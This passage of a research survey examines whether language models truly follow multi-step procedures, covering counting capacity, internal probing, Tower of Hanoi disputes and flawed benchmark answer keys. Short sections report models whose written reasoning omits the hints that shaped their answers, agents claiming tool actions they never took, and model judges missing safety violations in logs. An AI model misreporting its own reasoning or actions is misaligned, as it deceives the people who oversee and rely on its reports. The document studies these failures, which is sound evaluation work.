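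In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2024), Chen, Phang and colleagues checked whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. They distinguished two kinds of self-consistency. Hypothetical consistency means a model can predict what it would answer in a different context. Compositional consistency means its final answer stays the same when the tester replaces part of the problem with the model's own answer to that part.

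For example, a tester asks a model for (17 + 25) × 3, and it answers 126. When asked for 17 + 25 alone, it answers 41. The tester then substitutes 41 into the original problem and asks for 41 × 3, and the model answers 123. The first answer was right, but it can't have come from the sum the model gives separately. Repeating the questions would help rule out the possibility that 41 was a slip. If the model had also answered 123 to the original problem, it would have been consistent but wrong. Chen, Phang and colleagues found that several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did poorly on both kinds of consistency.

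A model can pass this test without following the steps. A solver who uses x²/y and adds and divides correctly will give answers that are consistent with each other.

### Tracking information between steps

In *FABLE*, Pallagani, Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,400 questions about how information passes between steps in recipes, driving directions and plans from a planning program. The questions ask, for example, whether a later step still needs an ingredient, whether two steps could happen at the same time, or between which steps something holds true. A program works out the answers from a graph of how the steps depend on one another.

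The main tests used three models with about 8 billion parameters. The one trained for reasoning, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, got 82.63% right, and the other two were often close to chance. Four graduate students who answered a sample of 96 questions averaged 96.1%. The gap between models and people was widest on questions whose answer is a range. The small DeepSeek model got 31% of those right for plans and 39% for driving directions, while people scored above 90%. Open models with up to 72 billion parameters also fell short of the human score, but the tests did not include the leading commercial models.

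The yes-or-no format makes some of these scores hard to interpret. For at least ten of the 24 combinations of question type and subject, every question has the same answer. For instance, no two steps in driving directions can happen at once, so the answer to questions about simultaneous steps is always no. A solver that gave the fixed answer to these 1,000 questions and guessed at random on the other yes-or-no questions would get about 65% overall without tracking any steps. Pallagani and colleagues kept the fixed answers deliberately, to see whether models could recognise such general constraints. But a model that tends to say no to questions about simultaneous steps will also appear to recognise the constraint.

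### A model's own account of its steps

Reading the model's written reasoning seems an easier way to find out which steps it took, but that reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer or describe a method the model didn't use. This can happen even in long procedures, where the model often has to write steps out in order to do them, as the running-total tests showed.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Similarly, an agent that took the purchase date from a customer's message could write a tidy justification that never mentions the message.

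A model's later explanation of its steps is even weaker evidence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

A model's written steps can also contradict its answer. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, worked out the right answer and then repeated its earlier wrong one. To check whether a model is using a written value, a tester can change the value and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that value.

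A log of an agent's actions is better evidence of what it did than the model's own account. Claw-Eval's simulated services each log the requests they receive, so a look-up that never happened can't appear in the log. Ye and colleagues used a model to classify 648 cases in which an agent failed the same task three times. In 2.5% of them, the main fault was that the agent reported an action it had never taken. A log shows that the agent called a tool, but not whether the result influenced its decision.

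### Who should read the record?

Ye and colleagues also compared two ways of checking the record. In one, a program searched it for forbidden actions, such as emailing someone the task had not authorised or closing a support ticket before solving the problem. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash read the full transcript, including every tool call, and the grading program's code. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the program had found in five agents' runs, and 37 of 96 across all 14 agents. Two people reviewed the 12 disputed cases without knowing which method had flagged them, and they agreed with the program's result in all 12.

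When given the services' logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations, and it wrongly flagged two of 50 clean runs. The judge could see what the agent did, although Ye and colleagues attribute the misses to grading without that information. The result shows that a model judge may fail to apply a fixed rule to a long record, but we can't infer from it how many violations a check of the final result alone would have missed.

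The same kind of judge did much better on open-ended questions, such as whether a summary is coherent. On a sample of 300 such questions, Claw-Eval's judges gave the same score as people 95% of the time.

### The case against strict process grading

A strict process grader can fail a correct run, because many procedures allow more than one order. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,885 everyday procedures from the how-to site wikiHow for five kinds of task. Models had to choose the last step, choose a missing step, find a step that came from another procedure, put shuffled steps in order, or write the next step. The models don't carry out the procedures, so the tasks only test how well they understand the steps.

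Putting steps in order was the hardest task. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered the original order for 63.0% of procedures. It did so for 86.8% of procedures with two steps and 33.1% of those with nine or more. But when it wrote complete procedures from the goal alone, a model judge found no fault serious enough to defeat the goal in 92.1% of them. Many of its "wrong" orders were therefore probably workable too, because some steps can be swapped without changing the result, such as measuring the flour and the cornstarch for cake flour.

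The reference procedure may also be wrong. Rahmani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 clean up the wikiHow steps, and when people checked 200 of the results, the majority verdict was that only 81.5% were correct. SOP-Bench's warehouse package inspection tasks had a worse fault, and Schabert and Peters left them out of their main results. The barcode tool reported a match whenever the order number was even, while the answer key used unrelated values. The tool and the key disagreed in 62 of 150 cases, so Schabert and Peters calculated that a model that followed the procedure perfectly could score at most 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the steps and 57% when it ignored the tool and read the barcode result from the input.

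Outcome grading rewarded the shortcut here because the test was broken. A process grader would have passed the faithful runs, but it would also pass an agent that faithfully followed a faulty procedure. One customer-service procedure in SOP-Bench listed the rule for escalating a case before the rule for treating it as resolved. Models that received the procedure step by step escalated cases they should have closed. Swapping the two rules cut the disadvantage of stepwise delivery on those tasks from 14 points to 4.

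Sometimes nobody knows which steps a task requires. Schabert and Peters tried to list the necessary tools for each SOP-Bench task from successful runs. When they used runs where the model received the whole procedure at once, stepwise delivery looked worse, and the reverse was true by about as much when they used stepwise runs. They settled for a lenient measure because the benchmark had no neutral list.

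Finally, the judge may be wrong. Rahmani and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority of three people on 82.5% of 200 plans, and it rejected about 15% of the plans that people had accepted. At that rate, a model whose plans were all valid would score only about 85%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. Either the judge accepts that model's plans more readily, or the sample of 200 gave a poor estimate of the judge's error rate. Small differences in score are therefore weak evidence that one model produces valid plans more often than another.

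### Matching the grading to the task

Grading only the outcome is enough when the user wants only the result, a wrong process is unlikely to produce it, and the steps can do no harm. Examples are sorting a long list and writing a program that must pass thorough tests. When the result is a yes-or-no verdict, the tester needs many varied cases, including some where the likely shortcuts give the wrong answer.

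Process grading is necessary when a step guards against something rare, can't be undone, or has to leave a record. Even then, the grader doesn't need to prescribe every step. For the refund, a program can search the log for a successful identity check on the right customer before the payment, and accept the remaining steps in any order that works. It can still grade the refund amount by outcome.

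A log of a model's actions is less useful for testing whether the model has structured competence, because much of the work may happen inside the model. The tester then has to ask for intermediate values or change a step, as with the x²/y formula. For open-ended plans with many good routes, the most practical choice is probably a model judge that looks only for serious faults, provided that people check a sample of its verdicts for each model it grades.

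## What happens inside a model that follows a rule and then loses it?

To study how a model carries out a procedure internally, researchers need a procedure simple enough that they know what to look for. Counting is one of the simplest, because the state is a single number and every step adds one to it.

Dai and Fan gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. Answers had to be exact, and the models could not use tools. Many models took the test both with and without reasoning mode, for a total of 296 measurements. Except when a test ended for another reason, such as running out of output space, every model counted correctly up to some length and then lost count. The median counting capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 in reasoning mode.

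Newer models did only a little better. The median was 27 for models released in 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026, while the amount of text a typical model accepts grew about eightfold. Capacity can also fall from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620, but Opus 4.7 stopped below 160.

### Finding the boundary

Dai and Fan tested each length once, starting from 1, and recorded whether the answer was right. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of capacity, because a model can make a single slip long before it loses count. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model gave an exact answer at some length beyond its first mistake. Testing more lengths also creates more chances for an early slip.

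Dai and Fan instead look for the cut that best divides the record into a part where the model is mostly right and a part where it is mostly wrong. Suppose a model is right at lengths 1 to 3, 5 to 8 and 11, and wrong at 4, 9, 10 and 12 to 15. With a cut after 8, it is right on 7 of the 8 lengths below and 1 of the 7 above. With a cut after 3, just before the first error, it is right on all 3 below and 5 of the 12 above. The record is about ten times as likely under the first pair of success rates as under the second. No other cut fits better, so the model's capacity is 8. Dai and Fan report a boundary only if two rates fit the record clearly better than a single rate for all lengths.

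Accuracy falls much more steeply at the boundary than it would from small independent slips. Under the pᵗ formula, a model with a 50% chance of counting 317 items correctly would have an 80% chance at 102 items and a 20% chance at 736. Claude Fable 5, whose capacity is 317, went from 80% to 20% between 313 and 345 items, as we would expect from a learned routine with a limited range.

The boundary is also more stable than the individual answers. When Dai and Fan rescanned the region around it five times in each of nine models, its position had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of capacity. Yet at any one length, the five answers were right or wrong together no more often than chance would predict. Scans that started from short lengths varied more, and a single scan could differ from the others by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

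### Changing the symbol, and losing a hundred

Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with the section sign (§). A model that counted items in the abstract would count equally well with any symbol. The same change barely affected Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a capacity of 351 with commas and 349 with section signs.

Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the choice of symbols for 6%. The rest came from particular pairings of model and symbols and from chance. The models' share depends on how much the models differ. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, it was only 39%, and the symbols accounted for 30%. The number of tokens per item explained little. So the routine depends partly on how the items are written, although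 a model that counts far with one symbol usually counts far with the others.

Past the boundary, some wrong answers are round numbers that the model gives often, and others miss by a constant amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479, far beyond the point where its full answers failed. This model reasons before answering, so it may have dropped the hundred in its written reasoning.

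### What a single pass can track

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every token's position gathers information from earlier positions and processes it. Information passes through the same number of layers before the next token is produced, however long the input is. To complete a procedure with more steps than layers in a single pass, the network therefore needs a way to do many steps at once.

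A network can split up the work of counting because additions can happen in any order. Two parts of the network could each count half the row, and a later layer could add the results. Following four objects through a series of swaps is harder because the order of the swaps matters, and theorists have proved limits on what one pass through the network can do with such tasks.

Counting is difficult partly because it requires precision. A position gathers information by taking a weighted average, and an average over 50 identical items is the same as one over 500. The network can get around this by including a different item in the average, such as a marker at the start. If the marker and each of n items get equal weight, the marker's share is 1/(n + 1). Going from 10 items to 11 lowers that share from 9.1% to 8.3%, which is easy to detect. Going from 500 to 501 lowers it only from 0.1996% to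 0.1992%, which is much harder to detect. Real models also receive information about each token's position, so this isn't their only way to count. Dai and Fan say that no theoretical result predicts or forbids counting at any given length.

When a model writes its steps down, each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it gets another pass through all its layers and can start from the result it has just written. Dai and Fan cite work by Feng and colleagues (2023) and by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showing that, in theory, a transformer can compute far more this way than in one pass.

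### Why written steps don't help with identical items

The median change in counting capacity was zero across the 77 models that Dai and Fan measured with reasoning on and off, although the preceding explanation implies that reasoning should raise it. The median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models. In 16 models, the reasoning run reached the output limit before the model lost count. Quadrupling that limit raised the median change across all 77 models to only one item, but ten of the 16 still had no clear boundary, so their capacity with reasoning is unknown.

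Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written total is useful only if the model can match it to the right item. In a list of sums, the model can write "after the line with 47, the total is 312" and find its place again, but a row of identical items gives it nothing to refer to. They tested this with three tasks whose steps are all distinguishable: following a chain of words that each point to the next, keeping a running total, and applying a table of rules to a stream of words.

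| Model | Identical items | Chain of words | Running total | Table of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 299 | 320 or more | 320 or more |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 115 | 320 or more | 320 or more | 320 or more |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 320 or more | 276 | 320 or more |

The test stopped at 320 steps, so for Gemini it shows only that these tasks were about as manageable as counting. The other two models went two to four times as far as they could count. In 12 of 13 cases, reasoning mode also raised the number of swaps that models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6, as the explanation predicts.

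In 434 of 697 failed counting attempts, the final number did not follow from the model's written reasoning. Many models copied out the row or wrote a numbered list, then gave the point where their copy stopped as the count. One counted to 1,000 and then wrote that it still had to count the actual items. Correct answers could also be unconnected to the written reasoning. One model stopped its tally at 93 and then answered 198, which was correct.

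### Where the count is, and which edits change the answer

Dai and Fan looked for the count inside six open-weight models. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers. A linear readout multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researcher chooses the weights to bring the sum as close as possible to the true count on some sequences, then tests those weights on others.

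Within the models' capacity, the readout worked at every depth tested. It was most accurate in the early layers, where the rounded result matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, and less accurate by the last layer. Beyond that capacity, it no longer gave the exact count at any depth. In the early layers it still rose as items were added, but at only 0.3 to 0.5 times its rate within capacity in five models, and barely at all in the sixth. In the last layer it fell as the true count rose. The early layers still carried some information about the count, but the later layers failed to turn it into an answer.

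Being able to read a count doesn't show that the model uses it, so Dai and Fan also edited the internal numbers and watched the answer:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Change the readable count at the final token | Essentially none in any model |
| Replace everything in the last layer at the final token with values from another prompt | The answer begins as it did for the other prompt |
| Shift the count at every item, from the middle layers on | In three models, the answer moves by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift; in the other three, it doesn't respond |
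| Replace the values for the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence with a different count | In tests on three models, the count continues exactly from the other sequence in 10 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases |

The first edit shows that the model wasn't using the trace of the count that the readout detected at the final token. The third edit suggests that some models build up the count across the items and collect it in the middle layers. Past the boundary, shifting the count in those layers had almost no effect.

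The last edit is the most informative about rule-following. Suppose the text shows 20 items, the transplanted values come from a sequence of 30, and five more items follow. A model that carries a count forward and adds to it should answer 35, although the text contains 25. The models did this in about half of the tests, which is hard to explain if they only match the length of a row to a remembered answer. But two of the three models gave the exact result in fewer than half the cases.

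The same edit partly worked on a history of swaps in one model, Gemma 4 26B. It moved the reported positions towards those of the other history, but the model still reported the first swap correctly. With reasoning on, the model reread the history and recovered the right positions in 38 of 39 cases.

### List counting fails in more than one way

Models miscount in different ways, and a count that runs out does not explain every model's errors. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven older open-weight models to count lists of 3 to 15 items. Qwen 2.5 32B got all 20 of its ten-item lists of common words right but only one of 20 eleven-item lists, where it tended to answer 12. It did better on even lengths than on odd ones, so no single boundary describes its failures. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always undercounted when it was wrong,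 and OLMo 2 32B tended to answer with one of a few middle-sized numbers.

All seven models counted random strings of letters and digits more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens, so long or awkward items weren't the cause.

When a model answered wrongly, a linear readout could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time. That suggests the error arose after the model had a usable count but before it wrote the number. But when Ait Hou and colleagues fitted the readout only on lists of up to 10 items, it got every list of 11 to 15 items wrong, so it had not found a general scale for numbers.

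Two Qwen models and Gemma 2 27B all tended to turn odd counts into even ones, but the same edit did not help them equally. Reversing and halving the output of one late part of the network fixed 20% to 25% of the odd-length errors in the Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In one test on Qwen, the edit broke more answers than it fixed (182 against 84).

Telling three of the models to list the items before giving the number was a much simpler change and worked better, raising accuracy to between 97% and 100%. The words in these lists are mostly different, so a model can keep its place while writing them, which it can't do with a row of identical letters. By the test of removing the supposed obstacle, these models could count to 15, and their errors came from having to answer immediately. Their success with a written list doesn't prove that they counted correctly without one, because numbering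 items is a different method.

### Addition without the school method

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models get sums right by using a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm. The heuristics belong to individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network. Each neuron responds to a narrow pattern, such as a result within a certain range, a particular remainder or two equal inputs. For 36 + 59, one neuron might make results from 90 to 99 more likely and another might do the same for results that end in 5, and the only number that fits both patterns is 95.

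This resembles the split between rough size and last digit that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), however, groups their work with studies that found structured mechanisms rather than heuristics, and says there is still no unified account.

The two descriptions may be closer than they sound. If an estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines the answer. Rules of this kind that cover every pair of inputs in some range are a real method of addition within that range, though not the one taught in school. The method's typical error would be an answer that is off by ten but has the right last digit, such as 105 instead of 95 for 36 + 59. When Gemma 4 26B counted without reasoning, it most often erred by exactly ten. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Dai and Fan did not trace those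 errors to neurons of this type.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristics in three small Llama models work only for one way of writing an arithmetic problem. If they did, the case for a general rule would be weak. The largest model, Llama-3-8B, solved 75% of a set of multiplications in symbols, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems, but many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Switching off these shared neurons ruined the model's arithmetic, while switching off an equal number of random ones had little effect.

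Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use the same machinery and that failures come from the state of that machinery. The sharing is well supported, but the repair is weaker evidence because the copying may simply have supplied the answer. The successful run had already solved the same problem, and many of the shared neurons respond to features of the result. The experiments covered only single operations with answers up to 999.

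### Was the rule-following an illusion?

The first version of the counting study, from May 2026, drew a much stronger conclusion than the current one. In it, Dai and Fan wrote that models were "incapable of stably executing simple learned rules". They argued that a model has a limited supply of count-like internal states, and that when these run out, the illusion of rule-following disappears and the model guesses. In the current version, they no longer call rule-following an illusion. They propose that counting measures a broader ability to maintain a summary of a task, and state that their results do not show that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

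The data support the later wording. Claude Sonnet 5 kept a running total through 320 steps, so its failure at 89 identical items can't come from a general inability to execute rules. Gemini's errors of exactly 100 aren't guesses either. In the first version, only Gemma 3 27B was inspected closely, and its readable count broke down where its answers did. The later work on six models showed a weakened signal beyond that point.

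Evidence that counting draws on a resource shared with other tasks also weakened. In the May tests, reasoning and coding questions disrupted one model's counting. In the later study, single scans suggested that applying a rule to a row of digits cut counting capacity by about a third in two models, but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan ran each test five times. In each model, only one added task still lowered the count, and Gemini's drop was hard to distinguish from the drop with a control task.

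The evidence linking counting capacity to performance on long tasks is mainly a correlation. Models that count further tend to have longer METR time horizons, even after controlling for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74 across 24 models). However, adding counting capacity to a general capability index did not clearly improve predictions of the time horizon.

A procedure can be real even if it fails beyond some limit. An eight-digit pocket calculator really adds, although it fails on a sum with nine digits. People also lose count of identical marks if they can't point at them or cross them off, and a model can't mark its input. Dai and Fan tested no people, so the comparison with human counting is informal.

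A better standard is whether the procedure is general within its limit and whether outside storage extends that limit. Models do well on the second criterion whenever the steps are distinguishable, but the evidence on the first is mixed. Some models can continue from a transplanted count, but Claude Sonnet 5's range shrank by three quarters when a section sign replaced the comma, a change that wouldn't affect a fully general procedure. This looks like a real but partly specialised counting routine, between a general rule and a memorised pattern.

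## When a model fails, could the test be at fault?

A model can fail a test because the test is flawed. The puzzle may have no solution, the answer key may be wrong, or the marking program may reject a correct answer because of its format. Critics raised such objections in June 2025, after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Newspapers reported the Apple study as a warning about the limits of reasoning models.

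### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Rules | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, only sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (N + 1)² − 1 moves |
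| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Roughly proportional to N |

To move N disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7 and eight take 255.

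The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves, and a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning mode did as well as the others or better. Reasoning mode helped at middle sizes, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, that happened at about eight disks. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size where scores collapsed, although they were well under their output limit.

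Shojaee and colleagues then supplied the algorithm for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them. This is a fair test of following a stated procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, but it is less fair for Checker Jumping, where the supplied algorithm tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

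### How sudden is the collapse?

An extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate it roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts. A step accuracy of 99.33% would give that result, and it would give these results at other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
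| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A model with a 3% success rate would fail all 25 attempts about 47% of the time. So a graph of success against the number of disks can appear to show an ability suddenly disappearing when the model is making the same rare mistake throughout. Sinha and colleagues similarly attribute failures on long, simple tasks to mistakes in execution.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain everything, though, because it would put the first mistake at about the same point however tall the stack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet it got past move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a sign that models apply a strategy inconsistently. The position of a first mistake varies a lot by chance, so a few such comparisons are suggestive at best.

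### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the tests had measured models' ability to write out long answers more than their ability to reason. One of his objections was that long solutions don't fit within the models' output limits. Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment.

The first version of the comment assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves repeatedly while reasoning. Readers pointed out that models usually write it once, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. At about 10 tokens per move, 8 disks take about 2,600 tokens, 12 take about 41,000 and 13 take about 82,000, so the limit of 64,000 rules out only puzzles with 13 or more disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models chose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote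 that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. For the rest, they reply that the first mistake usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. This is a good answer, because a model that stops on purpose leaves a correct but incomplete list, not one with an illegal move at step 40. Some failed attempts may still have been cut short on purpose, but neither side counted them.

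Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which makes output length an unlikely cause. The result doesn't show exactly where the limit is, because with ten attempts per size, even a complete failure would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

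Having two copies of the model take turns worked less well, with trouble starting at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but failed to follow a plan, going back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier. In Dai and Fan's tests, some 2026 models kept a running total for at least 320 steps, more than the 255 moves that eight disks require. Adding numbers is a different task, but the old threshold of eight disks is probably out of date for such models.

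### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people, yet the models scored zero for not solving these puzzles. This objection invalidates the results for those sizes, and Shojaee and colleagues no longer report them. They kept the smaller puzzles because most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

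Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases of the river-crossing puzzle. The model had little trouble when the boat held two people, which allows at most three pairs to cross, or when it held four and there were as many as 100 pairs. The earlier failure with three pairs therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general.

The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution, although it takes 197 crossings. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side. The solver only has to repeat this short cycle and remember who is left. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three people, where few routes work and there is no simple cycle to repeat.

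Length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued. In the Tower of Hanoi the next move is easy to choose, however many moves remain, while a short Blocks World solution can require a difficult search. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that asks for the fewest possible moves, although the marking program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works. The models may therefore have failed at the harder problem, though this doesn't show that they could have solved the easier one. The prompt in the current version of the study asks only for a sequence of moves.

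### Did random sampling cause the failures?

Drawing tokens at random can cause a wrong move at many points in a long answer. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether this explained the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. The model failed with eight disks and with four blocks in Blocks World, where it had succeeded 18.2% and 44.1% of the time, respectively, with random draws.

Unlucky draws therefore can't be the only cause of the collapse, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it they explain. Temperature zero seems to do harm of its own, as it did to the coding agent DeepSWE-preview, since the model failed puzzles it could often solve before. Each puzzle size also had only one starting position, so repeated attempts at temperature zero are nearly identical.

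### Writing the program and making the moves

Lawsen changed the form of the answer in his own experiment. He asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all with answers under 5,000 tokens. He calls the test preliminary, says he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical result, and gives no scores.

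The test with 15 disks is easier than it sounds, because the same few lines of code work for three disks or fifteen. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well established and probably in the models' training data. They compare the situation to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already has the answer, wants to know whether they understand the method.

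They are right that a model could write this program from memory. A tester could check for this by changing a rule, for example by letting disks move only between neighbouring pegs. The usual program would then produce illegal moves, and the shortest solution would grow to 3ᴺ − 1 moves. That variant is also well known, so a newly invented rule would be better. Neither side reports such a test.

But the reply doesn't support the conclusion that the models lacked the procedure. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm was in the prompt, so the models didn't need to remember it. If the models could already write the program, it isn't surprising that giving them the algorithm didn't help. They lacked a way to apply it for hundreds of moves without losing their place. The small model in the MAKER system, which didn't have to keep its place, rarely got a move wrong.

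A model that makes a mistake at move 100 of the Tower of Hanoi may still know the rule, just as a person may know a procedure but slip while doing ninety-five steps in their head. If the model wrote a correct program for a changed version of the puzzle, that would be good evidence of structured competence, because the program gives a rule for any number of disks. But it would not be evidence that the model can make the moves itself.

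That matters less when a program can do the work. Running a program is a better way to move disks than writing out each move. A refund policy is harder to hand over, because someone has to read the customer's message and judge whether "I only tried it on" means the item counts as opened. A program can enforce the order of the checks, but the model still has to make that judgement and keep track of what the customer has said.

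### Wrong answer keys

The puzzles had a simulator that could check every move, but tests of office work usually rely on an answer key that people wrote, which can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks from their main results because Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had found errors in them.

In one airline task, the policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, so the agent should issue nothing, but the answer key requires a $150 certificate. A retail task in the same benchmark requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy says the new item must be different. In both cases, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

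Other tasks were ambiguous. A retail customer might ask to pay "with the credit card" when several are on file. An agent that picks one without asking will pass on some runs and fail on others, and the tester may blame the model for all of that inconsistency.

Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues work, publishes scores for both sets of tasks. On its *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks, 13 agents score between 21.3% and 58.8%. On its page for the 26 clean tasks, the same agents score between 32.1% and 83.1%.

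OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51.6% on the full set, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, and 67.7% on the clean set, according to Princeton's page for that set. With five runs per task, those figures correspond to 129 successes in 250 runs and 88 in 130, so the model passed 41 of the 120 runs on the faulty tasks. Some of those tasks may have been merely ambiguous, but passing a task with a wrong answer key doesn't show that the agent did it correctly, so cleaning the benchmark removes undeserved successes as well as undeserved failures.

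Accuracy rose for all the agents, and predictability and safety improved for nearly all. The largest improvement was in how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results. For GPT-5.2, the average gap between the two fell from about 32 percentage points to 19. Rabanser and colleagues expected this, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Suppose an agent handles 80% of requests correctly and says it is 80% sure each time. If all 24 faulty tasks counted as failures, it would score only about 42% on the full set and appear badly overconfident.

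Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, partly because of how they are calculated. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that answers correctly five times is marked wrong five times, which counts as perfect consistency. Removing that task can lower the agent's consistency score, while removing an ambiguous task can raise it. Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change, and a wrong key can lower both figures about equally.

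Models still fail after a test's errors are removed. The best agent failed about one run in six on the cleaned airline tasks. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues rechecked questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove mistakes and ambiguity, and leading models still got some simple questions wrong, including school mathematics problems. A few wrong answers in the key may matter little on a hard test, but when a model scores 97%, they could account for most of its apparent failures, so only a clean test can show whether the model really made those last few mistakes.

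### Faults that remain in newer tests

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, also has some faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of the other upcoming flights. Those flights cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the right state, but the run fails because the answer key requires $1,628, a total that includes the cancelled flights.

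Checks that start from failed runs can find tests that wrongly fail an agent, but will miss tests that wrongly pass one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave two language models a rubric for checking τ-bench's airline tasks. Under the rubric, a failure counts as the benchmark's fault only if the agent followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request, so runs that wrongly passed are never reviewed.

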